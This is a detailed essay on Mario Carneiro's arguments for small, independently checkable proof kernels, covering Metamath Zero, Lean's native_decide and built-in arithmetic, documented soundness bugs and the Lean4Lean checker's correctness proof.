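# Mario Carneiro on small trusted kernels and independent proof checkers

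## The de Bruijn criterion and Carneiro's case for a minimal checker

Mario Carneiro is a logician who builds programs that check mathematical proofs. He wrote Metamath Zero, a proof checker he made as small as he could, and Lean4Lean, a second checker for Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write proofs that a computer checks step by step. Carneiro has also long helped maintain Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib. He is concerned with why anyone should believe the computer when it accepts a proof. He holds that trust should rest on a small checker that a sceptic can read, that other people can rewrite from scratch, and that can itself be proved correct.

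### From the user's text to the kernel

Take two propositions, a and b. If a holds, then b implies a, for the dull reason that a holds anyway. A Lean user might write this theorem as follows:

```
theorem a1i (a b : Prop) (h : a) : b → a := by
  intro x
  exact h
```

The first line states that b → a holds for propositions a and b, given an assumption, named h, that a holds. The two lines below it are tactics, commands that construct a proof without spelling it out. The first assumes b under the name x, and the second gives h as the proof of the remaining goal.

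Lean's elaborator, the large program that turns the user's text into fully explicit form, runs these commands and produces a proof term, the complete proof object:

λa : Prop. λb : Prop. λh : a. λx : b. h

In Lean, a proof of an implication is a function. For example, a proof that a implies (b implies a) takes two propositions, a and b, with a proof of each, and returns the proof of a. The language for writing such terms is small. In the stripped-down version that Carneiro uses for his theory of Lean in *Lean4Lean* (2024), an expression can only be a variable, a universe such as Prop, a named constant, a function applied to an argument, a λ-function or a "for all" type. Real proofs are long because the named constants refer to thousands of earlier definitions and theorems.

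The kernel is the part of Lean that accepts or rejects a finished proof. It works out the type of the term from the inside out. With a, b, h and x in the context, the rule for variables gives h the type a. The rule for λ then gives λx : b. h the type ∀x : b. a, which is abbreviated b → a. Applying the λ rule three more times gives the type of the whole term. The kernel compares this type with the statement and accepts the theorem because they match. If a faulty tactic had put x in place of h, the computed type would have ended in b → b, and the kernel would have rejected the term.

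So bugs in the tactics, or in the elaborator's handling of the proof, do not make an accepted proof invalid. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be a real proof: the kernel with its rules and axioms, the compiler that turned the kernel into machine code, the operating system and the hardware. In *Metamath Zero*, the conference paper on that checker, Carneiro (2020) warns that "trusted" is slightly misleading, since it means only that correctness depends on the component, whether or not the component deserves trust. However, the elaborator translates the statement as well as the proof, and the kernel receives only the translation, so someone who reads just the source text relies on the elaborator for what the theorem states, though not for whether it holds.

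### The criterion and its name

The idea behind this division of labour goes back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who conceived the proof-checking language Automath in 1968. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, describe it as the first working theorem prover. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, credit de Bruijn with the observation that checking formal proofs is an unusually safe job for a computer, because the program only has to check that each step obeys one of a small number of logical rules. The proof may run to megabytes, but the program stays short enough for a mathematician to inspect, and anyone who still doubts the result can run a different checker on the same proof. Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it allows independent checking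 by a small program, though they don't say who coined the name.

Carneiro uses the phrase "small trusted kernel" in the Metamath Zero paper and writes of "external checkers" in the Lean4Lean paper. The de Bruijn criterion thus describes his view in other people's terms.

Not every proof assistant meets the criterion or is designed to. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, describes the main alternative, which Robin Milner devised for the prover Edinburgh LCF. Milner's system performed each proof step but kept no record of it. It guarded against invalid proofs by making "theorem" a sealed data type, so code could obtain a theorem only by applying the inference rules. Keeping no record saves a great deal of memory, and Paulson is impatient with the air of superiority he hears from people who store their proofs. He grants, however, that a sceptic has to trust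 the system's kernel, because the system produces no certificate to check elsewhere.

Lean does keep proof terms, so independent checking is possible in principle. Whether the checker is small is a matter of degree. In his undated project proposal *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, Wiedijk put the kernel of HOL Light at about 700 lines of code, Isabelle's at 5,000 and Coq's at 14,000. Kernels grow partly because of computation. If the checker may settle certain equations by running an algorithm, proofs get much shorter, but the checker must then contain the algorithm. Barendregt and Wiedijk concede that this strains the criterion, but defend it on the ground that the basic steps of computation are simple.

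### Why care was not enough for Lean

Carneiro's argument in the Lean4Lean paper is historical. Lean's designers wanted a leaner kernel than that of Coq (now Rocq), an older proof assistant with a closely related logic. Reports of soundness bugs in Rocq appeared periodically, and Carneiro attributes them to the many interacting features in its kernel. For Lean, he defines a soundness bug as a fault that lets the kernel accept a proof of False, and therefore of any statement, with no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

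The plan worked for a while. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history, and several external checkers existed. Carneiro's earlier work on Lean's type theory had shown the logic consistent, assuming that standard set theory (ZFC) with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent for each natural number n.

Lean 4 came next and was an almost complete rewrite. The developers kept the old C++ kernel but extended it for speed, with built-in arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types (a tree whose nodes hold lists of trees, for instance) and direct access to the fields of a record. They introduced some soundness bugs in the process. The rewrite also made the old external checkers useless because it changed the programming interfaces they depended on. Two of the changes to the logic, nested inductive types and a rule that equates a record with the record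 rebuilt from its own fields, were deep enough that the consistency proof no longer applied directly.

Lean 3's clean record is weaker evidence of soundness than it looks, because bugs may have gone unreported. In his 2022 doctoral thesis, *Metamath Zero*, Carneiro himself lists the fact that no one has proved False in a system for a while among "sociological measures of correctness", along with the intelligence of its maintainers. Lean 4 may simply have had more people looking for faults. But Carneiro's conclusion does not depend on the Lean 3 kernel having been perfect, because it rests only on the fact that capable people who knew about Rocq's troubles set out to avoid them and ended up with soundness bugs anyway. He calls this a cautionary tale against hoping to do better "through sheer force of will", and he wants a process that prevents or corrects mistakes whoever is at work.

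Carneiro names three ways to build a trustworthy checker, which are testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification, meaning a machine-checked proof that the checker does what it should. He grants that Lean has a fairly robust test suite, but he expects it to catch few soundness bugs. Tests are good at catching faults that occur often and do limited harm. Soundness bugs are rare and usually occur in poorly tested code, where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong. A second programmer who starts from the rules of the logic might handle the forgotten case differently, and a correctness proof has to cover it. Lean4Lean is his attempt to supply the reimplementation and part of the verification.

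### A faulty prover can vouch for itself

When a proof checker is itself formally verified, something has to check the proof of its correctness. Carneiro (2019), in *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch*, points out that if the checker checks this proof itself, a bug in it may be what allows it to accept a proof that it has no bugs. Using a second prover only raises the same question about that prover. Carneiro still thinks a bootstrap, in which a system verifies itself, raises confidence a good deal, but it never removes the system from the trusted base. "The best we can do", he writes, is to shrink the bootstrap until people can easily inspect it. Barendregt (2007) had drawn a similar conclusion in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, holding that the last tool in the chain must have a basic simplicity if the regress is to stop.

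Carneiro's thesis illustrates this with a story. Penny has a proof with a million cases and wants to convince Victor, who has little time. She brings in Robo-Victor, a program that reads the whole proof and approves it. Seeing a program accept the proof is not enough to convince Victor. Robo-Victor can also prove its own reliability, but alone that proof is worth no more than a suspect's word. So Victor reads Robo-Victor's code, and Robo-Victor checks the code too. Because the two are prone to quite different mistakes, their agreement is stronger evidence than either's judgment alone. This works only if Victor can get through the code, and the thesis holds that direct inspection becomes less convincing in proportion to the code's size.

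Wiedijk was far less troubled by the same objection when he proposed that HOL Light should verify its own kernel. He replied that a human will also be paying attention, so the chance that a faulty checker wrongly certifies itself has only philosophical importance. That is reasonable as long as honest people write the correctness proof and watch over it. Carneiro asks for more than this. His design should require trust only in the checker's binary and the statement of what has been proved about it, not in the correctness proof or the compiler that built the checker.

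Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a separate and smaller worry. It prevents a consistent system of this strength from proving its own consistency. But as Wiedijk explains, the theorem about the checker is that the program implements its logic correctly, so if the logic is consistent, the program will never accept a proof of False.

### Metamath Zero

Metamath Zero is Carneiro's attempt to build a checker that Victor could read. It descends from Metamath, which Norman Megill developed in 1990 and in which practically the only operation is substituting expressions for variables. Metamath is so simple that people had written 17 verifiers for it by the time of the 2020 paper. But it treats definitions as axioms, so a bad definition can make the system inconsistent, and only one of the 17 verifiers checked for bad definitions. Metamath Zero adds little to Metamath beyond a proper notion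 of definition.

The verifier takes two files as input. The specification file is for human readers and belongs to the trusted base. It holds the axioms, definitions and theorem statements, but no proofs. The proof file is binary, and nobody needs to read or trust it. It may add definitions and lemmas, but no axioms. Carneiro explains the split with an imaginary competition to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The organiser publishes the specification, and people all over the world send in proof files, some in bad faith and some containing gigabytes of machine-learned output. If the verifier accepts one, the theorem must follow from the organiser's axioms, whoever sent the file. He complains that many proof systems contain convenience features that can lead to contradictions, on the understanding that "no reasonable person would use" them. Somebody then has to inspect the proof or vouch for its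 author, which in his view defeats the purpose of formalising it.

Separating the specification from the proof also leaves less to read. A specification of Fermat's Last Theorem has to define natural numbers and exponentiation, but not the modular forms that the proof depends on. Carneiro calculates that removing the theorems from set.mm, the main Metamath library of set-theoretic mathematics, and keeping the definitions would cut its formal content by 99.27%.

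The thesis uses the theorem from the start of this section as an example. The specification declares an implication arrow with two axioms: a1, which is a → (b → a), and mp, which yields b from a → b and a. The user writes the proof as `(mp a1 h)`, which applies mp to a1 and the hypothesis h. The accompanying proof assistant, Metamath One, fills in the substitutions to get `(mp a (im b a) (a1 a b) h)`, where `im` stands for the arrow, and compiles the result into a stream of instructions. The verifier executes the stream on a stack and never has to search. One instruction fetches an expression already built, another builds a new one, and a third applies an earlier theorem after checking that the substitution fits. Metamath One, like Lean's elaborator, is outside the trusted base.

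The verifier is also fast because the file's compiler ensures that each expression exists only once in memory, so the verifier can test two expressions for equality in constant time by comparing their addresses. The verifier goes through a theorem's statement each time the theorem is used, so checking a proof of length n takes O(mn) time, where m is the length of the longest statement. Quadratic time would require a statement about as long as the whole file. Carneiro constructs such a case and calls it unrealistic; on ordinary libraries the time is close to linear.

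In 2019 the verifier checked the set.mm library in under 200 milliseconds, a record at the time. In his thesis, Carneiro reports 195 ms on one thread of a 3.9 GHz Intel processor. Metamath's reference program took about 8 seconds, and the fastest Metamath checker took 0.7 seconds on an older machine and a smaller library. Carneiro admits that the comparison is unfair, because the translation into the new format added information and rearranged the proofs to make them quicker to check, but he replies that this is the purpose of the format.

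Carneiro also runs the verifier as a separate process, so that the operating system protects its memory from other programs. In a prover written in C++, certain programming errors anywhere in the code can corrupt the kernel's memory, however small the kernel is. A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translated it faithfully. Carneiro's plan avoids this assumption by proving a theorem about the bytes of the executable itself, as run by an x86-64 processor under Linux. This required a formal description of the processor, which he based on an existing one that was incomplete and hand-written. He counts both as advantages, because every line of the description enters the trusted base. The processor takes 1,095 lines, the underlying arithmetic and data structures 311, and the executable format with input and output another 237.

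The thesis did not complete the plan. In *Metamath Zero*, the slides for his defence on 13 June, Carneiro (2022) listed working verifiers in C, Rust and Haskell and a fairly stable proof assistant. He had also designed a programming language, Metamath C, for writing the verified verifier, and its compiler mostly worked. The compiler is meant to produce, along with each program, a proof that the program meets its specification. Carneiro had completed the half of this machinery that proves the bytes decode to the intended instructions, but not the half that proves the instructions do the right thing, which the verifier in Metamath C still needed. The thesis therefore describes the bootstrap theorem, that this verifier accepts only provable files, as "not yet complete". As of mid-2022, Metamath Zero had shown that a very small checker can be fast enough for a large library, but it was still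 only a projection that such a checker can be verified down to its machine code with reasonable effort.

### What the reader must still judge

Even if the bootstrap were finished and flawless, the checker would establish only that a certain string of symbols follows from certain axioms. Pollack (1997) says at the outset of *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* that a machine-checked proof concerns derivability, not truth. If a file defines "prime" in a way that includes the number 1, a perfect checker will still accept correct proofs that use this definition, even though they aren't about the primes.

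Carneiro requires the system to display the statement Robo-Victor checked in a form that nobody can confuse with a different theorem, so that Victor can confirm it is the one Penny announced. He notes that a surprisingly large number of proof assistants fail this test. His main remedy is the separate specification file, whose author can add simple theorems to show that the definitions behave as they should. Paulson would add legible proofs, since a wrong definition tends to be easier to notice when the steps of a proof don't go as expected. He thinks the danger is smaller in pure mathematics, where the definitions are mostly given, than in work on real systems, where a formal model never fits the world exactly. Metamath Zero's own correctness theorem is about a real system, so anyone who relies on it has to decide whether about 1,600 lines of logic faithfully describe an Intel processor and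 a small part of Linux.

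## Built-in arithmetic and native_decide: features that enlarge the trusted base

A kernel that only applied the rules of Lean's logic would be too slow for arithmetic on large numbers. Lean defines a natural number as either zero or the successor of another natural number, so 5 is the successor function applied five times to zero, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers this way would take impractically long. The Lean 4 developers therefore let the kernel do arithmetic on natural numbers with ordinary library code and settle yes-or-no questions by running compiled programs. Carneiro has complained about the growth of the fast arithmetic, but he included it in his own checker, Lean4Lean. He left out the compiled programs because there is no fixed limit to the code that such a proof might depend on.

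### Fast arithmetic

To simplify a + b, the kernel first simplifies a and b. If both become numerals, it passes them to GMP, a C library for large numbers, and uses the result as the sum. Every theorem about addition is proved from Lean's logical definition of addition, but the kernel does not check that the C code agrees with that definition.

In January 2021, Markus Himmel (2021) posted a one-line proof of False in a nightly build of Lean 4, in *Contradiction?*. The proof used a mismatch between Lean's definition of remainder and the C code that computed it. The definition makes the remainder of n divided by 0 equal to n, and the library included a theorem proving this, but the C code returned 0. Applied to 1, the theorem gives 1 mod 0 = 1. The kernel evaluated the left-hand side as 0, which gave 0 = 1. The axiom report was empty. Carneiro found the faulty line of C within minutes, and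 Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original author, corrected it the same day. De Moura confirmed that the fast functions are part of the trusted base and said he would add a switch to turn them off.

Carneiro counted seven such functions at the time. By September 2025 there were fifteen, including powers, greatest common divisors and bitwise operations, according to a list Robin Arnez gave Mr Proof (2025) in *Way to turn off integer optimisations?*. A few months earlier, in a discussion Niels Voss (2025) started, *Trusting native_decide*, Carneiro remarked that the list of primitives kept expanding and that the additions had introduced "not one but two soundness bugs". He didn't name the bugs, and although Himmel's fits the description, it isn't clear what the other was.

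Lean4Lean adds a check before it trusts the shortcut. When a file supplies a definition named Nat.add, Carneiro's checker confirms that the definition satisfies two equations:

a + 0 ≡ a  and  a + suc n ≡ suc (a + n)

Here suc is the successor function, and ≡ means that the two sides are equal by the logic's own computation rules. The equations justify the fast code on all numerals by induction on m. The first covers adding 0. If adding m to n gives the numeral for n + m, then by the second, adding m + 1 gives its successor, the numeral for n + m + 1. The original kernel checks only the function's name. Carneiro calls this technically unsound, but exploiting it would require replacing Lean's prelude, the file of basic definitions that everything else builds on, and Lean does not support doing so.

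A check of this kind would not have caught Himmel's bug, since the definition was right and the C code was wrong, but a checker with different arithmetic code might have. Lean4Lean uses the same runtime functions as Lean, but nanoda, an external checker written in Rust, uses a separate Rust library for large numbers. The Lean developer Henrik Böving pointed this out when a user asked whether the correctness of GMP was in effect an axiom of Lean. Fast arithmetic adds fifteen functions to the trusted base, but nobody disputes their correct values, and the author of another checker can use a different implementation.

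### Running compiled code inside a proof

Lean can prove that a large number is prime by running an algorithm that decides the question. The tactic `decide` has the kernel work through the algorithm step by step from the definitions, while `native_decide` compiles the algorithm and runs it. Kyle Miller explained how `native_decide` worked before 2026 in a discussion opened by Michael Rothgang (2025), *Linter for native_decide*. The tactic defines a constant c as the algorithm's answer and gives the kernel a short proof containing the expression `reduceBool c`. When the kernel reaches this expression, it has the compiled form of c executed and replaces the expression with the answer, true or false. Under the axiom `ofReduceBool`, whatever holds of `reduceBool c` also holds of c, so an answer of true proves that the number is prime.

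Böving puts the speedup at several orders of magnitude. But the trusted base grows to include the compiler, the runtime system, the back end that generates machine code, and any external code linked in, according to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Even a perfect compiler would not make `native_decide` safe, because users can tell the compiler to run something other than the definition. The annotation `extern` substitutes a function written in C or another language, and `implemented_by` substitutes another Lean function, but neither requires a proof that the substitute agrees with the original. François Dorais (August 2020) noticed in *Typo in Lean4's Int.add* that the definition of integer addition was off by one when both numbers were negative, so −1 + −1 was −1 under the definition. The external code that programs ran seemed to be correct. Such a mismatch can go unnoticed for a long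 time because proofs use the definition while programs use the substitute.

Native evaluation lets a single proof use both compiled code and logical definitions. Adam Topaz gave a minimal example in 2023 in *unsafe customizations*, a thread started by Arthur Adjedj (2023). Topaz defined `foo` as 0 and `bar` as 1, and marked `bar` as implemented by `foo`. The two are equal in the compiled program but unequal by definition, so False follows. The axiom report for this proof did at least list ofReduceBool, so a reader could see that the proof relied on compiled code.

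### The random Boolean

In October 2023, Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, showed that a proof could rely on compiled code without leaving any trace in the report. He defined a Boolean, here called `coin`, which reads one random byte and is true if the byte is at least 128. Slightly simplified, the proof has two lemmas:

```
theorem tails : Lean.reduceBool coin = false := rfl
theorem heads : Lean.reduceBool coin = true := rfl
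```

The proof `rfl` works when both sides of an equation compute to the same value. The kernel runs `coin` once for each lemma. Together, the two lemmas give false = true. Each succeeds half the time, so both succeed one time in four, and Carneiro told readers to rerun the file until it worked.

Lean should not have allowed a random value to pass as an ordinary Boolean. Its type for input and output represents an action as a function that takes a token standing for the state of the world, and anyone could construct such a token because the token type was not sealed. The axiom report was empty for a different reason. The axiom ofReduceBool is needed only to get from `reduceBool coin` back to `coin`, and Carneiro's proof doesn't take that step because its two statements about `reduceBool coin` already contradict each other. Lean had declared reduceBool as an opaque constant, one whose definition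 the kernel never unfolds, and the report omits opaque constants. Carneiro objected that reduceBool wasn't really opaque, since it had computation rules, which in this case were random.

He suggested making reduceBool itself an axiom. Morrison, one of Lean's developers, instead added a new axiom, trustCompiler, on which reduceBool would depend. The axiom initially stated False. Tomas Skrivan found that odd and proposed True, and Carneiro later objected, joking that "the robots" had found the axiom very effective. An automated prover can prove anything from an axiom that states False. Morrison changed the statement to True. An axiom that states True adds nothing logically and is there only to appear in the axiom report.

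Morrison also sealed the type of tokens, which blocked the original example. Carneiro replied with a variant that used only features working as designed. It puts the random choice in a function marked unsafe and uses `implemented_by` to attach that function to an opaque constant. He later added that sealing the type is not enough, because a program can save an old token and use it again. In Lean's logic this returns the world to an earlier state, but the real program ignores the token and continues.

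### Should an external checker accept it?

Carneiro was surprised that lean4checker, which passes finished proofs through the kernel a second time, had rejected his example from the start. Timo Carlin-Burns found that it also rejected a harmless use of reduceBool on a constant defined as true, with the same message about an unknown declaration. The program rebuilds the definitions without their compiled code, so the kernel has nothing to run.

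Morrison was content with this, saying they wanted the example rejected. Carneiro thought the checker should accept it and report a proof of False that depends on trustCompiler. In his view, anyone who uses reduceBool trusts every `implemented_by` as if it were an axiom. He had chosen an unsound one, so he considered the contradiction his own fault. He thought a checker could reasonably reject the proof only if reduceBool did not belong in the kernel at all.

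Carneiro is right that the purpose of a checker is to establish that a proof's conclusion follows from the listed assumptions. A rejection caused by missing code doesn't show whether it does. But lean4checker did not list the assumptions. Carneiro warned in the same discussion that it would pass a proof built on a bad axiom, so a user who only looked at whether it succeeded could be misled. Morrison's preference was safer for such a user. Lean4Lean doesn't support reduceBool either, and Carneiro argues in his paper that this matters little because Mathlib and many other projects avoid the feature.

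In the same discussion, Carneiro also defined a soundness bug in a way that excludes any proof of False that needs extra axioms. A contradiction that depends on native evaluation is still a bug, and he suggested calling it a safety bug. He was referring to memory safety, the guarantee that ordinary code cannot read or write outside its own data. Suppose a program defines an index as 0, proves that it is a valid position in a list of three items, and then has the compiler replace it with 6. Lean accepts the proof, but the program reads past the end of the list.

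By this standard, the random Boolean was a soundness bug when he reported it, because the axiom report was empty. After the fix, the same contradiction was at most a safety bug. The distinction depends on how Lean labels the proof, because readers use the label to tell whether they have to trust the compiler.

### What Carneiro asked for

The name of the trustCompiler axiom suggests that one has to trust only the compiler. In *ofReduceBool and all that* (May 2025), Carneiro argued that the axiom covered "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler" and was therefore useful only for checking that a proof did not depend on it. Böving disagreed about `bv_decide`, a tactic for statements about fixed-width binary numbers. It sends hard problems to an external solver, then runs compiled Lean code to verify the solver's certificate. All the substitutions that affect this code are in Lean's core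 library, so Böving argued that the set is limited and people can review it.

Carneiro answered that someone who reads the finished proof cannot tell whether `bv_decide` or something else produced the native evaluation. To demonstrate this, he wrote a file that defines a constant `lie` as false and uses an annotation called `csimp` to make the compiler replace it with true. Unlike `implemented_by`, `csimp` requires a proof that the two are equal, but Carneiro supplied an unsafe proof that refers to itself. He made the annotation local so that it left no trace later in the file, and redefined `bv_decide` to use the resulting contradiction. The last theorem in the file states False and gives `bv_decide` as its proof. Its axiom report lists only `ofReduceBool`, and the printed definitions look normal. The deception is visible only in the compiled code, which returns true.

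His main proposal was a report for native evaluation like the one Lean already prints for axioms. It would list every `extern` and `implemented_by` that a computation uses, and the axioms behind every `csimp` proof. He suggested it in early 2025 in reply to Alex Meiburg (2025), who in *idea* wanted a version of `native_decide` that rejects all such substitutions. Such a version would rule out too much, since even natural number addition runs on external code, but Carneiro thought a list of approved exceptions could cover the basic functions. The compiler has to record the information as it works, because the stored files contain only its output and not the replacements it made.

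Jason Rute suggested a trustworthy tactic for the common cases that people now give to `native_decide`. Carneiro agreed that a fast evaluator limited to pure computation, without `extern` or `implemented_by`, would be very useful. He thought the kernel could also be improved, calling its evaluation algorithm "not really optimized at all".

Neither proposal would make an executable fully trustworthy. A Lean theorem about a program concerns its logical definition, and the compiled code may behave differently. In Voss's thread, Carneiro said that closing this gap takes something like CakeML, CompCert or Metamath Zero, and that Lean is not going to become such a system. CakeML and CompCert are compilers, for a dialect of ML and for C respectively, with machine-checked proofs that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. Lean users can still verify programs by assuming the compiler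 is correct, but Carneiro wanted limits on what the compiler may substitute before anyone relied on that assumption.

### The case for trusting it

Miller had defended `native_decide` in Adjedj's thread as "no worse of a situation" than an ordinary mathematics paper whose authors wrote a program to calculate something. But he would believe a proof without native evaluation if Lean accepted it, whereas with native evaluation he would have to trust the author to have checked the substitutions and the compiled result. The comparison with an ordinary paper is fair, but many people use a proof assistant to avoid taking an author's word for such things. Carneiro thought Miller had gone slightly too far in saying that one should only really trust theorems that don't depend on `ofReduceBool`. The axiom is not supposed to be inconsistent, and a reader who audits the substitutions can still have good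 reason to believe the result.

By late 2025 AI systems had made the question more pressing. In *Automated verification of native_decide*, GasStationManager (2025) noted that Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5 were all using the tactic in proofs, and offered an AI agent to replace those steps with explicit proofs. In the discussion, Mirek Olšák argued that `native_decide` should eventually become trusted, because the kernel will never be as fast as compiled code. He thought the usual objections could be met in time. Someone could verify the compiler as a long-term project, and `native_decide` could track which unsafe functions it had relied on, or run only those in a trusted part of the compiler.

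Carneiro also wanted tracking. Olšák was more hopeful about verifying the compiler, but Böving replied that the developers do not want to do this at present, because they would have to repair the proofs whenever they changed the compiler. Böving considered a separate, trustworthy engine for native computation more realistic, an idea close to Carneiro's restricted evaluator. He also explained that explicit proofs cannot replace every use of native_decide, because a certificate from an external solver may run to hundreds of megabytes, and a record of the check would be as hard for the kernel to process as the certificate itself. The AI-written proofs that GasStationManager had seen mostly involved small computations, for which explicit proofs are feasible.

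### One axiom per computation

Mathlib does not allow `native_decide`, but its automated tests did not enforce the ban in May 2025, when Rothgang wrote a check for it. In *About native_decide*, a thread started by Alfredo Moreira-Rosa (2025), Weiyi Wang justified the ban by saying that the idea that Mathlib might be wrong because of `native_decide` spreads easily, even if it isn't true. Moreira-Rosa had used the tactic as a stopgap in his own project, and the kernel-checkable proof that replaced it was about ten times slower. Avoiding the tactic can be much easier for mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said that he lost very little by banning it, because the proof is conceptual and he saw no place where `native_decide` would help.

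Lean's developers have since changed the tactic. On 3 February 2026, Joachim Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that `native_decide` and `bv_decide` would run their computation before the proof reaches the kernel. If the answer is true, the tactic adds an axiom asserting that specific result, which the kernel treats like any other axiom. Breitner deprecated ofReduceBool and trustCompiler. The change appeared in version 4.29.0 on 27 March 2026, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0 (2026-03-27)* describes it under the heading "One Axiom per Native Computation". The axiom report now gives each computation a name that includes the tactic that ran it, and users can click the name to jump to its place in the source.

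This gives Carneiro much of what he asked for. The kernel no longer has to run compiled code for these tactics, so an external checker can accept their proofs and show the axioms, as he had wanted lean4checker to do in 2023. Each axiom also makes a specific claim that a reader can test. In his tampered file, the axiom would now assert that a constant is true when its visible definition makes it false, and a reader could find the error by unfolding the definition. But testing the claim for a long computation means repeating the computation. The report still doesn't list the substitutions that the compiled code used, which was his main request, and someone determined could presumably forge an axiom with `bv_decide` in its name.

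Marc Ilunga's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published on the blog of the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a bug found that year in Lean's compiled string-slicing function. The function could return a whole string where the logical definition gives an empty one, which was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem through `native_decide`. This was not a soundness bug in the kernel, and the new axiom report listed the native computation by name.

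## Lean4Lean: a second checker and the attempt to prove it correct

Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean to replace the external checkers that stopped working when Lean 4 arrived. It was the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official C++ kernel, and he wrote it in Lean so that he could prove it correct in Lean. The checker has worked for years, but its correctness proof is unfinished. Work on the proof has exposed a soundness bug in Lean and a mistake in Carneiro's earlier theory.

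### Rechecking a library

When Lean compiles a file, it saves the file's definitions and theorems, with their full proof terms, in an `.olean` file. Lean4Lean reads these compiled files, so it doesn't need the source text or the tactics in it. It first sorts the declarations, which are stored in no particular order, so that each comes after the ones it refers to. It then checks them one by one with its own code. The checking function takes a new declaration and the environment, which is the collection of everything accepted so far, and returns either an environment that includes the new declaration or an error.

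Rechecking is useful even if the official kernel has no bugs. Lean users can write programs that extend Lean, and such a program can add a theorem to the environment without sending it to the kernel at all. The older tool lean4checker catches this by running the C++ kernel again on the compiled files. Lean4Lean has the same interface and shares some of lean4checker's code, so Carneiro could measure the cost of his kernel by timing the two tools on the same libraries:

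| Library | C++ kernel | Lean4Lean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 37.01 s | 44.61 s | 1.21 |
| Batteries (extended standard library) | 32.49 s | 45.74 s | 1.40 |
| Mathlib with its dependencies | 44.54 min | 58.79 min | 1.32 |

Carneiro ran both checkers on a single thread of a 12-core Intel i7-1255U at 2.1 GHz. He attributes the speed gap mainly to Lean's compiler and how it lays out data in memory, and doesn't expect the gap to close until the compiler improves.

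More recent figures come from the Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs many checkers on the same tests. It lists 40.3 minutes for Lean4Lean on Mathlib, and Lean's *Checker "official"* lists 33.7 minutes for the C++ kernel, so Lean4Lean took about 20% longer. Lean4Lean rejected all 97 of the Arena's invalid test files. It did not accept 7 of the 150 valid ones, including a large development on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations that the official kernel accepts in about 11 minutes. Such failures inconvenience a proof's author but do not let invalid proofs through.

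### A deliberate copy

In his slides from June 2025, Carneiro calls Lean4Lean a "carbon copy" of the C++ kernel, with the same caches and the same shortcuts for deciding whether two expressions are equal. It even uses the same data type for expressions, which he imported from Lean. This makes it a less independent check than a kernel written from the rules of the logic without looking at the existing code.

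Lean4Lean follows the official kernel closely, partly for a practical reason. Deciding whether two expressions are equal by computation can take an astronomical number of steps in the worst case, and the kernel finishes quickly on real proofs only because its heuristics suit them. A checker with other heuristics might get stuck on a proof that the official kernel checks in a second. The main reason, however, is verification. Because the two programs do the same things in the same order, most of the oddities that Carneiro found while formalising Lean4Lean were also in the C++ kernel. He therefore hopes that a correctness proof for Lean4Lean will be strong evidence that the official kernel is correct, since C++ makes it much harder to prove that directly.

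However, according to the project's README, *Lean-for-Lean*, Lean4Lean probably shares some bugs with the C++ kernel and is "not really an independent implementation". *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reported one such bug, which Lean4Lean had because Carneiro had ported the official kernel's code for inductive types. Lean4Lean is therefore a weak form of reimplementation, one of the three safeguards Carneiro names, and its value depends more on another of them, verification.

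Writing Lean4Lean in Lean has a similar trade-off. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so Carneiro can prove theorems about the program in the language he wrote it in. He also wanted users to be able to see how the kernel simplifies or checks a term, as they already can with the elaborator. In slides from July 2024, Carneiro reports that people started experimenting with the code at once. David Renshaw used it to visualise the steps of a surprisingly slow computation, and Rishikesh Vaishnav built a tool called Lean4Less on it. Carneiro would like Lean4Lean to replace the C++ kernel eventually. Researchers have published faster methods of simplifying terms, but in his 2025 abstract for the project Carneiro considers them too risky to adopt without verification.

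He concedes that there are reasons not to use Lean for a truly independent checker, and points to checkers in Scala and Rust. He doesn't explain the reasons, but some are clear. A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could affect Lean4Lean as well as the proofs it checks. The official kernel also has to check Lean4Lean's correctness proof, which brings back the problem of using a prover to verify itself.

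### From kernel code to typing rules

To prove the checker correct, Carneiro first had to define what a correct answer is. He did this with a relation, written

Γ ⊢ e ≡ e′ : α

which means that e and e′ are equal expressions of type α, given the variables and their types listed in Γ. To say that e has type α, he writes that e is equal to itself at type α. Thirteen rules define the relation. One rule makes a function applied to an argument equal to its body with the argument filled in, and another makes any two proofs of the same proposition equal.

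The rules determine which equalities hold, but no method can decide this in every case. Carneiro shows this with a function f that follows a Turing machine step by step and returns 0 if the machine stops. Under a certain false assumption, Lean's logic allows the definition of f, and whether f(0) equals 0 by the rules then depends on whether the machine ever stops. No program can decide that for all machines. Lean's kernel therefore accepts only some of the equalities that the rules allow. Carneiro wants to prove that whatever the kernel accepts is valid, not that it accepts every valid proof, since it rejects some.

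The rules cover the six kinds of expression in Carneiro's stripped-down language, but the kernel's data type has twelve. He connects the two with a translation that drops annotations, replaces each local definition with its value, and writes numerals in terms of zero and successor. Numerals in that form are slow to compute with, but this does not matter because the translation is used only in the proof and never has to run. Accessing a field of a record is the hardest case to translate, because the result depends on the record's type and is unique only up to ≡. Carneiro therefore had to define the translation as a relation between expressions rather than a simple function.

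The kernel is a tangle of functions that call one another. Carneiro found that he could untangle it by treating calls to just four of them separately, and he gave each a specification:

- `inferType` computes the type of an expression. If it returns α, the expression is well-typed and has type α. A faster mode skips some checks, and its specification assumes that the expression is already known to be well-typed.
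- `whnf` simplifies an expression until its outermost form is visible, for example until it is clear whether a number is zero or a successor. The result must be equal to the original.
- `whnfCore` does the same without unfolding definitions, and has the same specification.
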